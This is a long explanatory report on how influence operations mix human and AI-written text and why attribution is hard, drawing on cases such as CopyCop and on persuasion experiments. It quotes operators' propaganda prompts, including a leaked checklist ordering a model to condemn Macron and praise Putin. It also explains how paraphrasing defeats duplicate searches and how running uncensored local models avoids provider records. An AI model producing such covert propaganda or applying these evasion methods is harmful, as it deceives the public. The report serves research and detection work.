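# Human-edited AI text in influence operations and the problem of attribution

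## Influence operations, mixed authorship and the meanings of attribution

An influence operation is an organised, deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state broadcasters, exiled opposition movements and marketing firms hired by clients all run such operations. Most of their tools are older than AI: fake social media accounts, personas (invented people under whose names an operation publishes) and fronts (seemingly independent organisations that the operation secretly runs). Since at least 2023, operators have also used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They therefore often publish mixed text, whose content or wording comes partly from a person and partly from a model.

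Researchers and companies define influence operations slightly differently. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) defined them as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions. OpenAI's investigators look for actors who conceal their identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which operators only "typically" conceal their origin, sponsorship or coordination. That definition covers people who used Claude to write copy for openly Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik. These actors still used some deception, because they passed Russian claims through a chain of outlets so that the claims looked independently confirmed.

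### One article, from order to audience

In 2025 Argentine authorities arrested Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian alleged to be a cult leader, and the local edition of Rolling Stone ran a critical article about him. On October 27 that year, several news sites published an apparent refutation under the name of what seemed to be a Spanish-speaking journalist. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), this piece came from an operation that the company nicknamed Trolling Stone, which had users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably other countries.

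Someone first has to decide what such an article should argue, and here that stage is the hardest to trace. OpenAI connected the activity in Pakistan to a for-hire business and found instructions sent to the user there, including a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account, but it named no client. The chain of command is a little clearer in an Africa-focused operation that OpenAI described alongside this one. There the user pasted in Russian-language edits and detailed feedback and attributed them to a manager.

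A Russian-speaking user edited the Rudnev article in ChatGPT on October 26, the day before publication. OpenAI did not state who or what had written the earlier version. ChatGPT translated other articles about the case from Russian into Argentine Spanish, so a person may have written this one in Russian, but the record is equally consistent with a machine draft. Some regional outlets in Argentina appear to have published the operation's articles, but OpenAI could not confirm how the outlets had received and accepted them.

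To amplify the refutation, operators then generated comments accusing Rolling Stone of bad journalism and posted them under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music. Some of the comments linked to it. A reader who followed the link saw what looked like an annoyed member of the public and an independent journalist, but both came from the same operation.

Analysts mostly use the Breakout Scale to judge how far an operation gets. The investigator Ben Nimmo published it with the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories run from activity in one community on one platform (1) through pickup by mainstream media (4) to a policy response or a call to violence (6). Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that this lets analysts rate impact without measuring changes in anyone's behaviour. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence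 Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but has limits for others.

OpenAI put Trolling Stone at the low end of Category 4 because it had placed content on Argentine news sites, even though its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. A campaign can therefore reach a high category because a few editors accepted its content. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion, although generative AI can increase their quantity and quality.

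### The May 2024 report

Before there were many cases to study, researchers thought mostly about automation. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda cheaper and easier to scale. They also expected it to be harder to detect, because older campaigns were often identifiable by their repeated text and a model can word every message differently.

OpenAI's first report on the subject, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), described something more piecemeal. Nimmo, who had by then joined the company, wrote it. It covered five operations:

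- Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news organisations
- Bad Grammar, a Russian network that spammed Telegram with comments
- Spamouflage, a Chinese network that praises Beijing and attacks its critics
- the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian website operation
- Zero Zeno, the work of an Israeli campaign firm, STOIC

All five operations used OpenAI's models, but none used them exclusively. Operators still wrote posts by hand and copied old memes from around the internet. Nimmo said in an NPR story, Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, that the operators were mixing human and AI generation rather than "giving up on human generation and shifting to AI".

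Spamouflage is the clearest example. Some of its accounts on X posted comments generated by OpenAI's models. Before and after those comments, the same accounts published a larger volume of posts that seemed to have been written by people using a language that wasn't their own. The evidence is stronger for the generated comments, because OpenAI had the originals and could match them. It judged the other posts to be human from signs such as unidiomatic English, but another company's model could in principle have produced some of them.

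In early 2024, none of the five operations rose above Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, and Bad Grammar stayed at Category 1. By February 2026, OpenAI was placing Trolling Stone and the Africa-focused operation at the low end of Category 4.

### How people and models share the writing

A human-edited draft is text that a model wrote and a person then changed. In a hypothetical case, an operator asks a chatbot for 600 words against a port contract with a foreign company. She cuts the last paragraph, adds the name of a local councillor and sends the piece to a newspaper.

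With AI-polished text, a person writes a draft and a model rewords or corrects it. Suppose a retired sailor writes 600 angry words in poor English against the same port contract. He has a chatbot fix the grammar and make the piece sound like a newspaper column, then publishes it.

In print the two articles might look alike. The sailor found his own arguments and borrowed his phrasing, whereas the operator supplied a position and used the model to generate the arguments. Asking whether AI wrote either article misses this difference. Real operations use AI in both ways. The Doppelganger team that worked in French used ChatGPT to generate some articles and proofread others. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) describes a network with links to Iran that used ChatGPT to check and revise articles, then offered them to small and mid-sized online outlets under seven invented bylines. A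 text can also go back and forth several times. In the Africa-focused operation, the manager sent edits that the user fed back into the chatbot. After a few rounds, nobody may be able to say which label fits.

The division of work between human and model is clearer in machine translation. Another Doppelganger team used OpenAI's models to translate apparently original Russian articles into English and French for one of the operation's websites. The model chose the words of the English version, while the claims and their order came from the Russian author.

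Operators also have models rewrite existing news. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, which had used Claude to write new articles and rework ones by legitimate journalists. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. In a reworked article, the facts may come from a reporter unaware of the operation, the slant from the operator's instructions, and the wording from Claude.

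In the last form, which Spamouflage used, an account or website publishes human and AI items side by side. Each item may be entirely human or entirely AI, so a correct finding about one post does not carry over to the others.

These forms overlap in practice. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova using Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles, combining translation, rewriting and drafting. Anthropic compared the model's role in such newsrooms to that of a sub-editor.

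### Three kinds of attribution

Attribution can mean three different findings, and reports on influence operations do not always keep them apart.

Machine-origin attribution is a finding that a model wrote or altered a text. People attempt it with AI-text detectors, which score how likely a text is to be machine-written, or by looking for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer places in a model's word choices to recognise its output later. Model attribution is a finding about which model or model family the writer used. The most direct method is text matching, in which a model provider (the company that runs the model) compares published text with its records of the model's output. Actor attribution is a finding about which individuals, company or state ran or ordered the operation.

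LKM's sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic could establish that the network used Claude to produce its articles, and it could name the firm, but it could not establish who had paid. The articles mostly supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and on its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers with a stake in that conflict might be involved, but it could not confirm this, and it found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

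An outsider with only a detector would have known much less. A score of "probably machine-written" fits both an LKM article and one that an honest small publisher drafted with a chatbot. Knowing that the model was Claude would not have ruled out many suspects either, since anyone can open an account. Identifying the firm took investigative work, and even that shows only who ran the sites, not who ordered the articles.

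### Who can see what

No single observer sees the whole path from order to audience.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see | Best placed to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, pasted-in drafts, model output, account data | Edits made elsewhere, use of other companies' models, how a text reached an outlet | Which model, and sometimes who typed the prompts |
| Social platform | Account histories, administrators' locations, links between accounts, reach | How anyone drafted the text | Which accounts belong together |
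| News editor | The submitted text, the cover letter, the author's biography and emails | Prompts, earlier drafts, the people behind a persona | Whether the author exists |
| Outside researcher | Published text, web domains, copied passages, archived pages | Private logs and account data | Which sites and fronts belong together |
| State agency | Intelligence, and records that it can compel companies to hand over | Prompts to models that run on the operators' own computers | Who ordered the operation |

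The provider's great advantage is that it can see an operation before anything is public. Anthropic's investigators can watch actors plan a campaign, choose targets and write the material. Providers also see requests that leave no trace in the published text. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the people promoting a body called the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

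AI providers have less information about how their output is used once it is published. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that it does not always know how others distribute what its products generate. Matching generated text against public posts can show where some of it appeared. OpenAI found six of the seven tweets that a user had generated in one batch for Rybar, a Russian network, each on a different X account, though it could not confirm how they got there. Matching works best on unedited text. Anthropic found one Telegram post that reproduced the Sputnik Moldova editor's Claude output exactly, while related headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti differed slightly.

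Providers also cannot see how people use other companies' models. In October 2025 a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The posts that OpenAI then found online did not appear to come from its models, and the user's reports mentioned Chinese models run on the operators' own machines. OpenAI therefore had good evidence about the actor but no evidence of which model, if any, had written the posts.

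Goldstein and colleagues warned that social platforms would struggle to tell whether a campaign used a language model unless AI developers helped them. Platforms do, however, have account data. Facebook's settings showed that a Page posing as an Argentine news outlet had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, and a lead from Meta, Facebook's owner, started OpenAI's investigation of the Africa-focused operation.

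A news editor sees the pitch itself, including the cover letter, which ChatGPT also wrote in the Iranian case. Editors can easily check a persona. OpenAI searched a Norwegian research database and the University of Bergen's library for "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose commentary African news sites had published, and found no record of him. The same search would have given an editor good reason to reject the article, but it would not have shown who invented Godsin or whether a model wrote the commentary.

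Outside researchers work from public traces. In two of the 2024 cases, the operators published text that revealed their use of a model. Bad Grammar posted a model's refusal messages as comments, and IUVM published website tags that included the model's reply. More often, the useful traces show coordination. On September 11, 2025, LKM's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which anyone could have noticed. Researchers sometimes know more about the people involved than the provider does. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was in the network.

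State agencies can trace operations further up the chain of command because they can compel testimony and records and draw on intelligence, though the amount of that evidence they publish varies. OpenAI notes that Meta linked Spamouflage to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement", while the FBI attributed some of the activity to a unit within China's Ministry of Public Security. Both attributions date from 2023, the year before OpenAI reported that the network was using its models.

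## An experiment with propaganda drafted by GPT-3 and selected by people

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, researchers from Georgetown and Stanford surveyed American adults to test whether a language model could write convincing propaganda. They showed respondents short articles from real Russian and Iranian campaigns, along with articles on the same topics by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the real ones, and equally persuasive with a little human help.

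### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long, which journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns with likely state ties. For each article they wrote a thesis statement, a one-sentence summary of what the propagandist seemed to want readers to believe. One thesis was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Several of the six theses were false or debatable.

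To get GPT-3 to write on the same topics as the original propaganda articles, the researchers gave it one or two sentences from each original that made its main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to show the style and structure they wanted. GPT-3 then produced a headline and an article. The researchers collected three articles per topic, 18 in all, and at this stage rejected outputs only for being too long or too short.

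The final sample had 8,221 respondents. Each read two articles, one about Syria and one about another topic, and rated how much they agreed with each article's thesis statement. They also rated the other four thesis statements without reading anything on those topics, and these ratings served as the control.

| What respondents read | What people contributed | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
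| No article on the topic | Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | The whole article | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | A basic prompt | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended point | A basic prompt, then rejection of two articles | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | A better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| Best-scoring GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | A better-written prompt, then a choice of one article in three | 52.7% |

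A few weak articles account for most of GPT-3's 3.9-point shortfall against the original propaganda. Two of the 18 never made the intended claim in either the headline or the text, and without them the difference was no longer statistically significant. Articles from edited prompts also did not differ significantly from the originals. Respondents rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly as the originals for trustworthiness and writing, although only 38.7% found the originals trustworthy.

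### What the people did

People edited the prompt and screened GPT-3's outputs, but nobody changed the wording of a finished article. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so the researchers simulated an operator fluent in English by replacing the excerpt in the prompt with their own clean thesis statement and correcting the three example articles. A person then read each output and rejected any that did not make the intended point.

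People supplied the argument and chose among GPT-3's drafts but did not edit them, so respondents read the model's own wording. One of its drone articles put the death toll at more than ten people a day, and in the next sentence at seven a month and four a week. A line editor would probably have fixed this, but the experiment can't show whether the correction would have persuaded more readers. The difference between selecting and editing also matters for identifying text as machine-written, because picking the best of three drafts leaves the model's phrasing intact, while line editing replaces some of it.

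The 52.7% figure needs more caution than the others. In a review with the same title as the study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford pointed out that the comparison is circular. The "best" articles are the ones that scored highest in the survey itself, and dropping the low scorers always raises the average. The top scores also depend partly on luck. Each topic had roughly 2,700 readers shared among at least seven articles, so if the split was even, fewer than 400 people read each one. With samples of that size, the top scorer among three equally persuasive articles would beat their average by about two percentage points by chance. That could explain some, but probably not all, of the 5.3-point lead over the original propaganda. Some of GPT-3's articles really were weaker than others, so an operator who could test drafts on readers would gain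 something.

### When people do edit

A more recent experiment did let people edit the text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of these paragraphs, and most of the changes were minor. Propagandists who answer to a manager may edit more heavily than these ordinary survey participants, but the result suggests that much mixed text reaches readers nearly as the model wrote it.

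Other participants read both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem more confident and better educated, and the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. That would help an operation like Spamouflage, whose English is unidiomatic.

The AI changed readers' impressions of the writer less when it had more of the writer's own text to work from, but it still changed them. On the traits that readers scored from 0 to 100, ratings shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model knew only how strongly the writer agreed with the proposal. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was asked to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was asked to "rewrite" it. In a follow-up, new readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and the AI text was more persuasive where it had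 distorted the writer's image more.

### Paraphrased messages

Influence operations also use copy-and-paste campaigns, in which many accounts post the same message, partly because people tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. Readers and platforms can spot identical posts, but a model can avoid this by rewording the message for each account, producing AI-polished text in bulk.

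Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether this helps. They took repeated messages from two real Twitter campaigns, #StopTheSteal (about the 2020 US election) and #Plandemic (a COVID-19 conspiracy theory). They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, paraphrase each message using as few of the original words as possible. In mid-2024, 1,200 Americans saw a feed of ten posts on each topic. About a third saw feeds in which seven posts repeated the campaign's message word for word. Another third saw paraphrases in those seven places, and the rest saw control posts.

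Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the claims across the whole sample. People who saw the paraphrases perceived more public support for the campaign's broad story than the control group did. The increase among people who saw verbatim copies was about two-thirds as large and was not statistically significant. Dash and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the two groups directly, so these results don't establish that paraphrasing works better than copying.

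The results for sharing were similar. People who had seen verbatim copies were less willing than the control group to share a post from the campaign, while people who had seen paraphrases were not. The difference between the verbatim and paraphrase groups was again not statistically significant. Paraphrasing may keep obvious repetition from hurting a campaign, but there is little evidence here that it makes the campaign more persuasive.

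It didn't hide the campaign from readers either. Participants rated both kinds of post above 5 on a six-point scale of how hard the writers were trying to persuade. However, seven posts out of ten is a high proportion, and many participants already knew and disbelieved these stories, so a subtler campaign on an unfamiliar topic might do better. In an exploratory analysis, paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats.

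### Why varied wording weakens searches for duplicates

Paraphrasing has a clearer advantage against searches for duplicate posts. The simplest search looks for identical text, and a looser one counts how many words or phrases two posts share. Two paraphrases in the experiment made the same false claim in different words: "the vaccine is actually riskier than the virus" and "the vaccine is more unsafe than the virus". An exact search would miss the match, and a word count would find less overlap if the rest of each post also differed. On average, paraphrasing increased vocabulary variety by 44% and reduced similarity of meaning by only about 7%.

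Because the meaning changes so little, a search by meaning can still group many of these posts. It converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Dash and colleagues used this method to find the original copy-and-paste messages, linking only posts that were at least 90% similar. A lower threshold would catch more paraphrases, but it would also link posts by ordinary supporters who happen to share an opinion.

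Duplicates are also evidence of coordination. Fifty accounts that post the same forty words almost certainly have a common source, while fifty that express the same opinion in different words may simply agree. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, a policy brief by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) on their experiment, raises the same problem for full-length articles, which become harder to trace to one source when their style varies. Investigators then have to rely more on evidence that paraphrasing doesn't change, such as posting times and account records.

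AI-text detectors did not make up for the loss. Dash and colleagues ran five of them on the #StopTheSteal posts, counting the copied messages as human-written and the paraphrases as AI-written. The detectors' average accuracy across the two kinds of post ranged from 51% to 64%, when guessing would give 50%. One detector labeled almost 99% of the human messages as human but fewer than 5% of the paraphrases as AI.

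### Newer models

GPT-3 is an old model, and current ones write far better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research, found that AI can match human experts at writing persuasive static text, the format Goldstein and colleagues tested. Models have a further advantage in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 16,088 conversations, models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders such as professional canvassers did.

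Readers don't seem to discount a message much when they learn that AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), AI-written messages about public policies moved participants' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Labeling the messages as AI-written did not significantly change this effect, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

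An operator using a current model could therefore expect articles at least as persuasive as GPT-3's, and would probably have to discard fewer of them. But the 19-point gap between people who read GPT-3's articles and the control group doesn't mean the operator could move public opinion by that much.

### From a survey to a real operation

Part of that 19-point gap may not reflect persuasion. The survey asked respondents whether they agreed with a claim that an article had just asserted, and Stafford suggests that someone with no strong view might reasonably lean towards the claim for that reason alone. The control group had read no article, so comparing it with the readers can't separate this reaction from a real change of mind. The comparison between GPT-3 and the human propagandists is less affected, because readers of both kinds of article had the same reason to agree.

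Stafford also objected that the study did not measure lasting beliefs or behaviour. Later experiments have partly filled this gap, though with chatbots rather than articles. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made British adults more likely to take steps such as signing a real petition with their name and email address. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot shifted opinions when told to present social media favourably, and that more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

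The main experiment by Velez and colleagues points to a larger problem with survey results, which is that they can overstate how much a chatbot persuades people in everyday use. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved it by 21 points. The main reason for the difference was that the everyday chatbot lacked opportunities to persuade. 40% of the people with the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage economic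 topics.

A propaganda article has a similar problem, because most people never open it. Suppose an article raises agreement by 19 points among its readers, and one in a hundred people in the target country reads it. National agreement then rises by about 0.2 points, even if every reader is as attentive as a paid respondent and nobody hears the other side. Trolling Stone got only a handful of Facebook reactions, which suggests that one reader in a hundred is optimistic for many operations.

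Better text and greater influence therefore need separate evidence. The GPT-3 experiment supports DiResta's view that AI can improve the quality of campaigns, but it doesn't settle whether those campaigns affect public opinion, a question she left open in October 2026. Surveys of readers also can't cover every use of AI. DiResta notes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft campaign doctrine, which the public was never meant to read.

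According to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Researchers at Clemson University studied this by tracking fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 as they spread through social media and into Google searches. Such a story can succeed with people who don't believe it if they look it up or argue about it, but a survey that measures agreement would count those cases as failures.

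## CopyCop: news rewritten by machine and published with little editing

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation that invents damaging stories about Ukraine and the governments that support it. Its operators produce forged documents, deepfakes and interviews with supposed whistleblowers, publish them on websites that look like news outlets, and use pro-Russian influencers to spread them. According to Facta's *Storm-1516 the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025), researchers at Clemson University first identified the operation in December 2023, and Microsoft later named it. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) reports 77 Storm-1516 campaigns up to May 2025. The operation is still active. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* cites a Microsoft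 count of more than 1,000 AI-generated videos in the first quarter of 2026.

CopyCop is the operation's network of imitation news sites. The security company Recorded Future now uses the name for the whole of Storm-1516, while some other researchers use it only for the websites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes at least 300 new sites to the network in the first nine months of 2025.

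Most of the articles on these sites are genuine news stories that a language model has rewritten, often with a political slant. They make each site look like a working newspaper, which gives the operators a plausible place to publish invented stories. But only six of 35 US-themed sites that the operators registered in January 2025 had carried one of the operation's own stories or been mentioned on social media by September.

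DCWeekly, the forerunner of these sites, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes its reported owner, John Mark Dougan, as a former US sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia. When the New York Times linked newer sites to DCWeekly in March 2024, Dougan said he owned them but denied that they belonged to a Russian operation.

Technical records tie DCWeekly to the rest of the network. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reports that the site shared a TLS certificate, the credential a website uses to set up secure connections, with another CopyCop site and with the server that counted the network's visitors. The counting software numbers each site it tracks, and DCWeekly was number 1 of 12.

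In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's computers. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that messages in the data confirm that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, funded him. The messages also include proof of payment for the fake websites, sent by a man who, according to earlier media reports, belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Bernhard (2026) adds in *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"* that the data contain a simulation of the program Dougan built to spread AI-written articles in bulk. CORRECTIV, the German newsroom that published both stories, checked samples of the leak against other records, and one of Dougan's correspondents confirmed an email in it.

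### What changed when DCWeekly adopted AI

DCWeekly first copied articles and only later used a model to rewrite them, so it offers a rare chance to compare the same operation with and without AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before it was publicly exposed. Their paper, *Generative propaganda* (2025), analyses the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023.

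Researchers dated DCWeekly's switch from copying articles to rewriting them with AI to September 20, 2023. They could trace every earlier story to another website, most often RT or the American site The Gateway Pundit. The operators had copied the text word for word and sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's. From September 20, searches for phrases from the articles found no matching source, but many stories still had the same facts, people, quotations and images as an article published elsewhere that day. One story from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it didn't necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

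The sudden change in wording is good evidence for the date, and the notice leaves little doubt that a model was involved. The notice is weaker evidence that the model was GPT-3, because language models can give wrong information about themselves.

After switching to AI, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch. Wack and colleagues left out the two months just before the switch because output had dropped then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time. AI may also have saved work in choosing source articles, because leaked notes show that a model scored possible sources for importance. For example, a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75.

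The range of topics seems to have widened too. Wack and colleagues had a program sort the site's vocabulary into 28 topics and estimate how much of each article belonged to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread across topics:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two has about 0.69. The average entropy rose from 0.29 before AI to 0.45 after.

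This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more of them. A newspaper that ran one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would cover them all and still average 0. The site's sources are better evidence of a wider range. DCWeekly had depended on a few highly partisan sites whose slant already suited it, but AI let it add that slant to mainstream American stories or translate Russian state media. Its articles also dealt more with guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

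To test persuasiveness, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the survey in effect compared stolen text with a model's rewriting of stolen text. With only ten articles per period, the survey could also have missed a modest loss of quality.

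For investigators, the switch removed an easy clue, because they now had to match facts and images instead of searching for copied sentences.

### Instructions left in the articles

CopyCop's operators gave investigators a new clue when they published parts of their exchanges with the model, such as the instructions or the model's comments on its own work. These are called prompt leaks. More than 90 articles on one UK-themed CopyCop site contained the same instruction to rewrite the story from a conservative position, against French president Emmanuel Macron's liberal policies and in favour of working-class French citizens. All of them drew on the French outlets La Croix or TV5Monde. A note elsewhere listed who should look good (including Republicans, Donald Trump and Russia) and who should look bad (including Democrats, Joe Biden and big corporations).

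Anyone who had read these articles would have removed such notes. The posting pattern also suggests that nobody read them before publication. Most of the sites appeared to upload automatically every hour, and by March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's. Recorded Future judged that software very likely handled at least part of the writing and publishing.

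The operation took more care with its invented stories. In April 2024 a site called the London Crier claimed that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought Highgrove House, a home of King Charles, for £20 million. One social media post sharing the story drew over 250,000 views in 24 hours. Recorded Future classed such stories as human-produced. By 2025 the distinction between human-produced and machine-written stories was less clear. A Silver City News "exclusive" about a coming Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a note on the aims of "this rewrite", so a model had reworked the text before publication, though a person may have written the original.

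The operators also changed models. In 2024 the leaked text pointed to OpenAI. By September 2025, Recorded Future believed that they were running an uncensored version of Llama 3, Meta's freely downloadable model family, on their own servers. Its evidence came from several places:

- An article on a fake Texas site included a model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future gave March 2023 as the true date for the closest candidate, and noted that models can get this date slightly wrong.
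- In a French television interview, Dougan showed code that used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine.
- At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of AI models and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama.

When operators run a model on their own servers, no provider has records of its output, so investigators cannot match published text against them. They have to work from the articles and whatever they can learn about the operators.

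### The French articles

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, examined CopyCop's French-language output. They collected 2,646 articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 of the network's sites, and called the collection PROPAGIA. Hosts were already taking the sites down, so the researchers saved what they could still reach. For comparison, they used 2,385 articles by human journalists on similar subjects, supplied by the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France.

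They had a language model, Qwen3.6, read each PROPAGIA article and flag possible leaks. It found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites:

- In 115 articles, a model commented on the task, for example by noting that the original story did not mention Macron.
- In 81 articles, a model claimed an identity or expertise, typically 30 years of experience in some field. Most of these were on one website.
- In 42 articles, English words or sentences appeared in the French text.

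Each flagged article has only one label, so the total is 238, or 9% of the collection. Leaks are therefore strong evidence about the network but of little help in judging any one article, since the other 91% had no flagged leak. Icard and colleagues treat the counts as approximate because they used a single model and did not check it against human judgments. Some of the English fragments are also weak evidence, such as an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email, which blogging software can add automatically.

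### The ten-point checklist

One leak was far more informative than the rest. A French article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, opened with a checklist in English on which a model had marked off ten instructions:

1. Extract the article from the source page.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different while keeping its essence and characters.
4. Don't mention other media.
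5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Zelenskyy.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them.
9. Talk about Vladimir Putin positively.
10. Don't write about people whom the source doesn't mention.

Icard and colleagues compared these instructions with differences they had measured between PROPAGIA and the SIPA articles. They did not test for the effects of instructions 2, 9 and 10.

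| Instruction | What the researchers measured | SIPA | PROPAGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3: extract and reword | Articles sharing over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | Nearly 10% |
| 4: no other media | Share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 5 to 7: condemn Macron, Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military | Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 5 to 7: the same | Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
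| 8: France's economic problems | Negative sentiment | Lower and steady | Higher, rising towards the end |

The objectivity score is the number of factual markers, such as names, dates and amounts, divided by the total of factual and subjective markers, so a passage with three factual markers and one subjective marker would score 0.75. PROPAGIA scored lower than SIPA on 19 of the 20 most common topics. The exception was the Epstein scandal, the subject of the article with the checklist. The topics came from automatic sorting that nobody had yet checked by hand.

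Some of these matches are closer than others. An order to condemn three targets should produce more opinionated text, and it did. An order not to mention other media would remove phrases like "Le Monde reported", but it wouldn't stop a writer from quoting a minister, so it only partly explains the shortage of quotations. Rewording a source also doesn't explain why CopyCop's articles repeated one another's sentences, though reusing the same material across many sites would.

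A larger problem is that the two collections differ in several ways at once, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge. PROPAGIA is machine-written propaganda from 84 fake sites, and SIPA is human-written journalism from 12 real sources. Human propagandists also write vague, negative articles with few sources. The checklist shows that the operators asked for some of these features, but it comes from a single article. The other leaked comments suggest that similar instructions were common, but they don't establish that all 2,646 articles followed the same ten instructions.

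The checklist is also an unreliable record of what the model wrote. It lists a direct condemnation of Macron and cites a phrase beginning "We firmly oppose". In the article, that phrase refers to conspiracy theories, and the text below the checklist never mentions Macron. The article does include the praise of Putin, with a reference to his "clear-sighted and objective vision". The instructions were hard to satisfy because the tenth conflicts with the demands to condemn or praise people whom the source may not mention.

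### Identifying a model by having it rewrite the text

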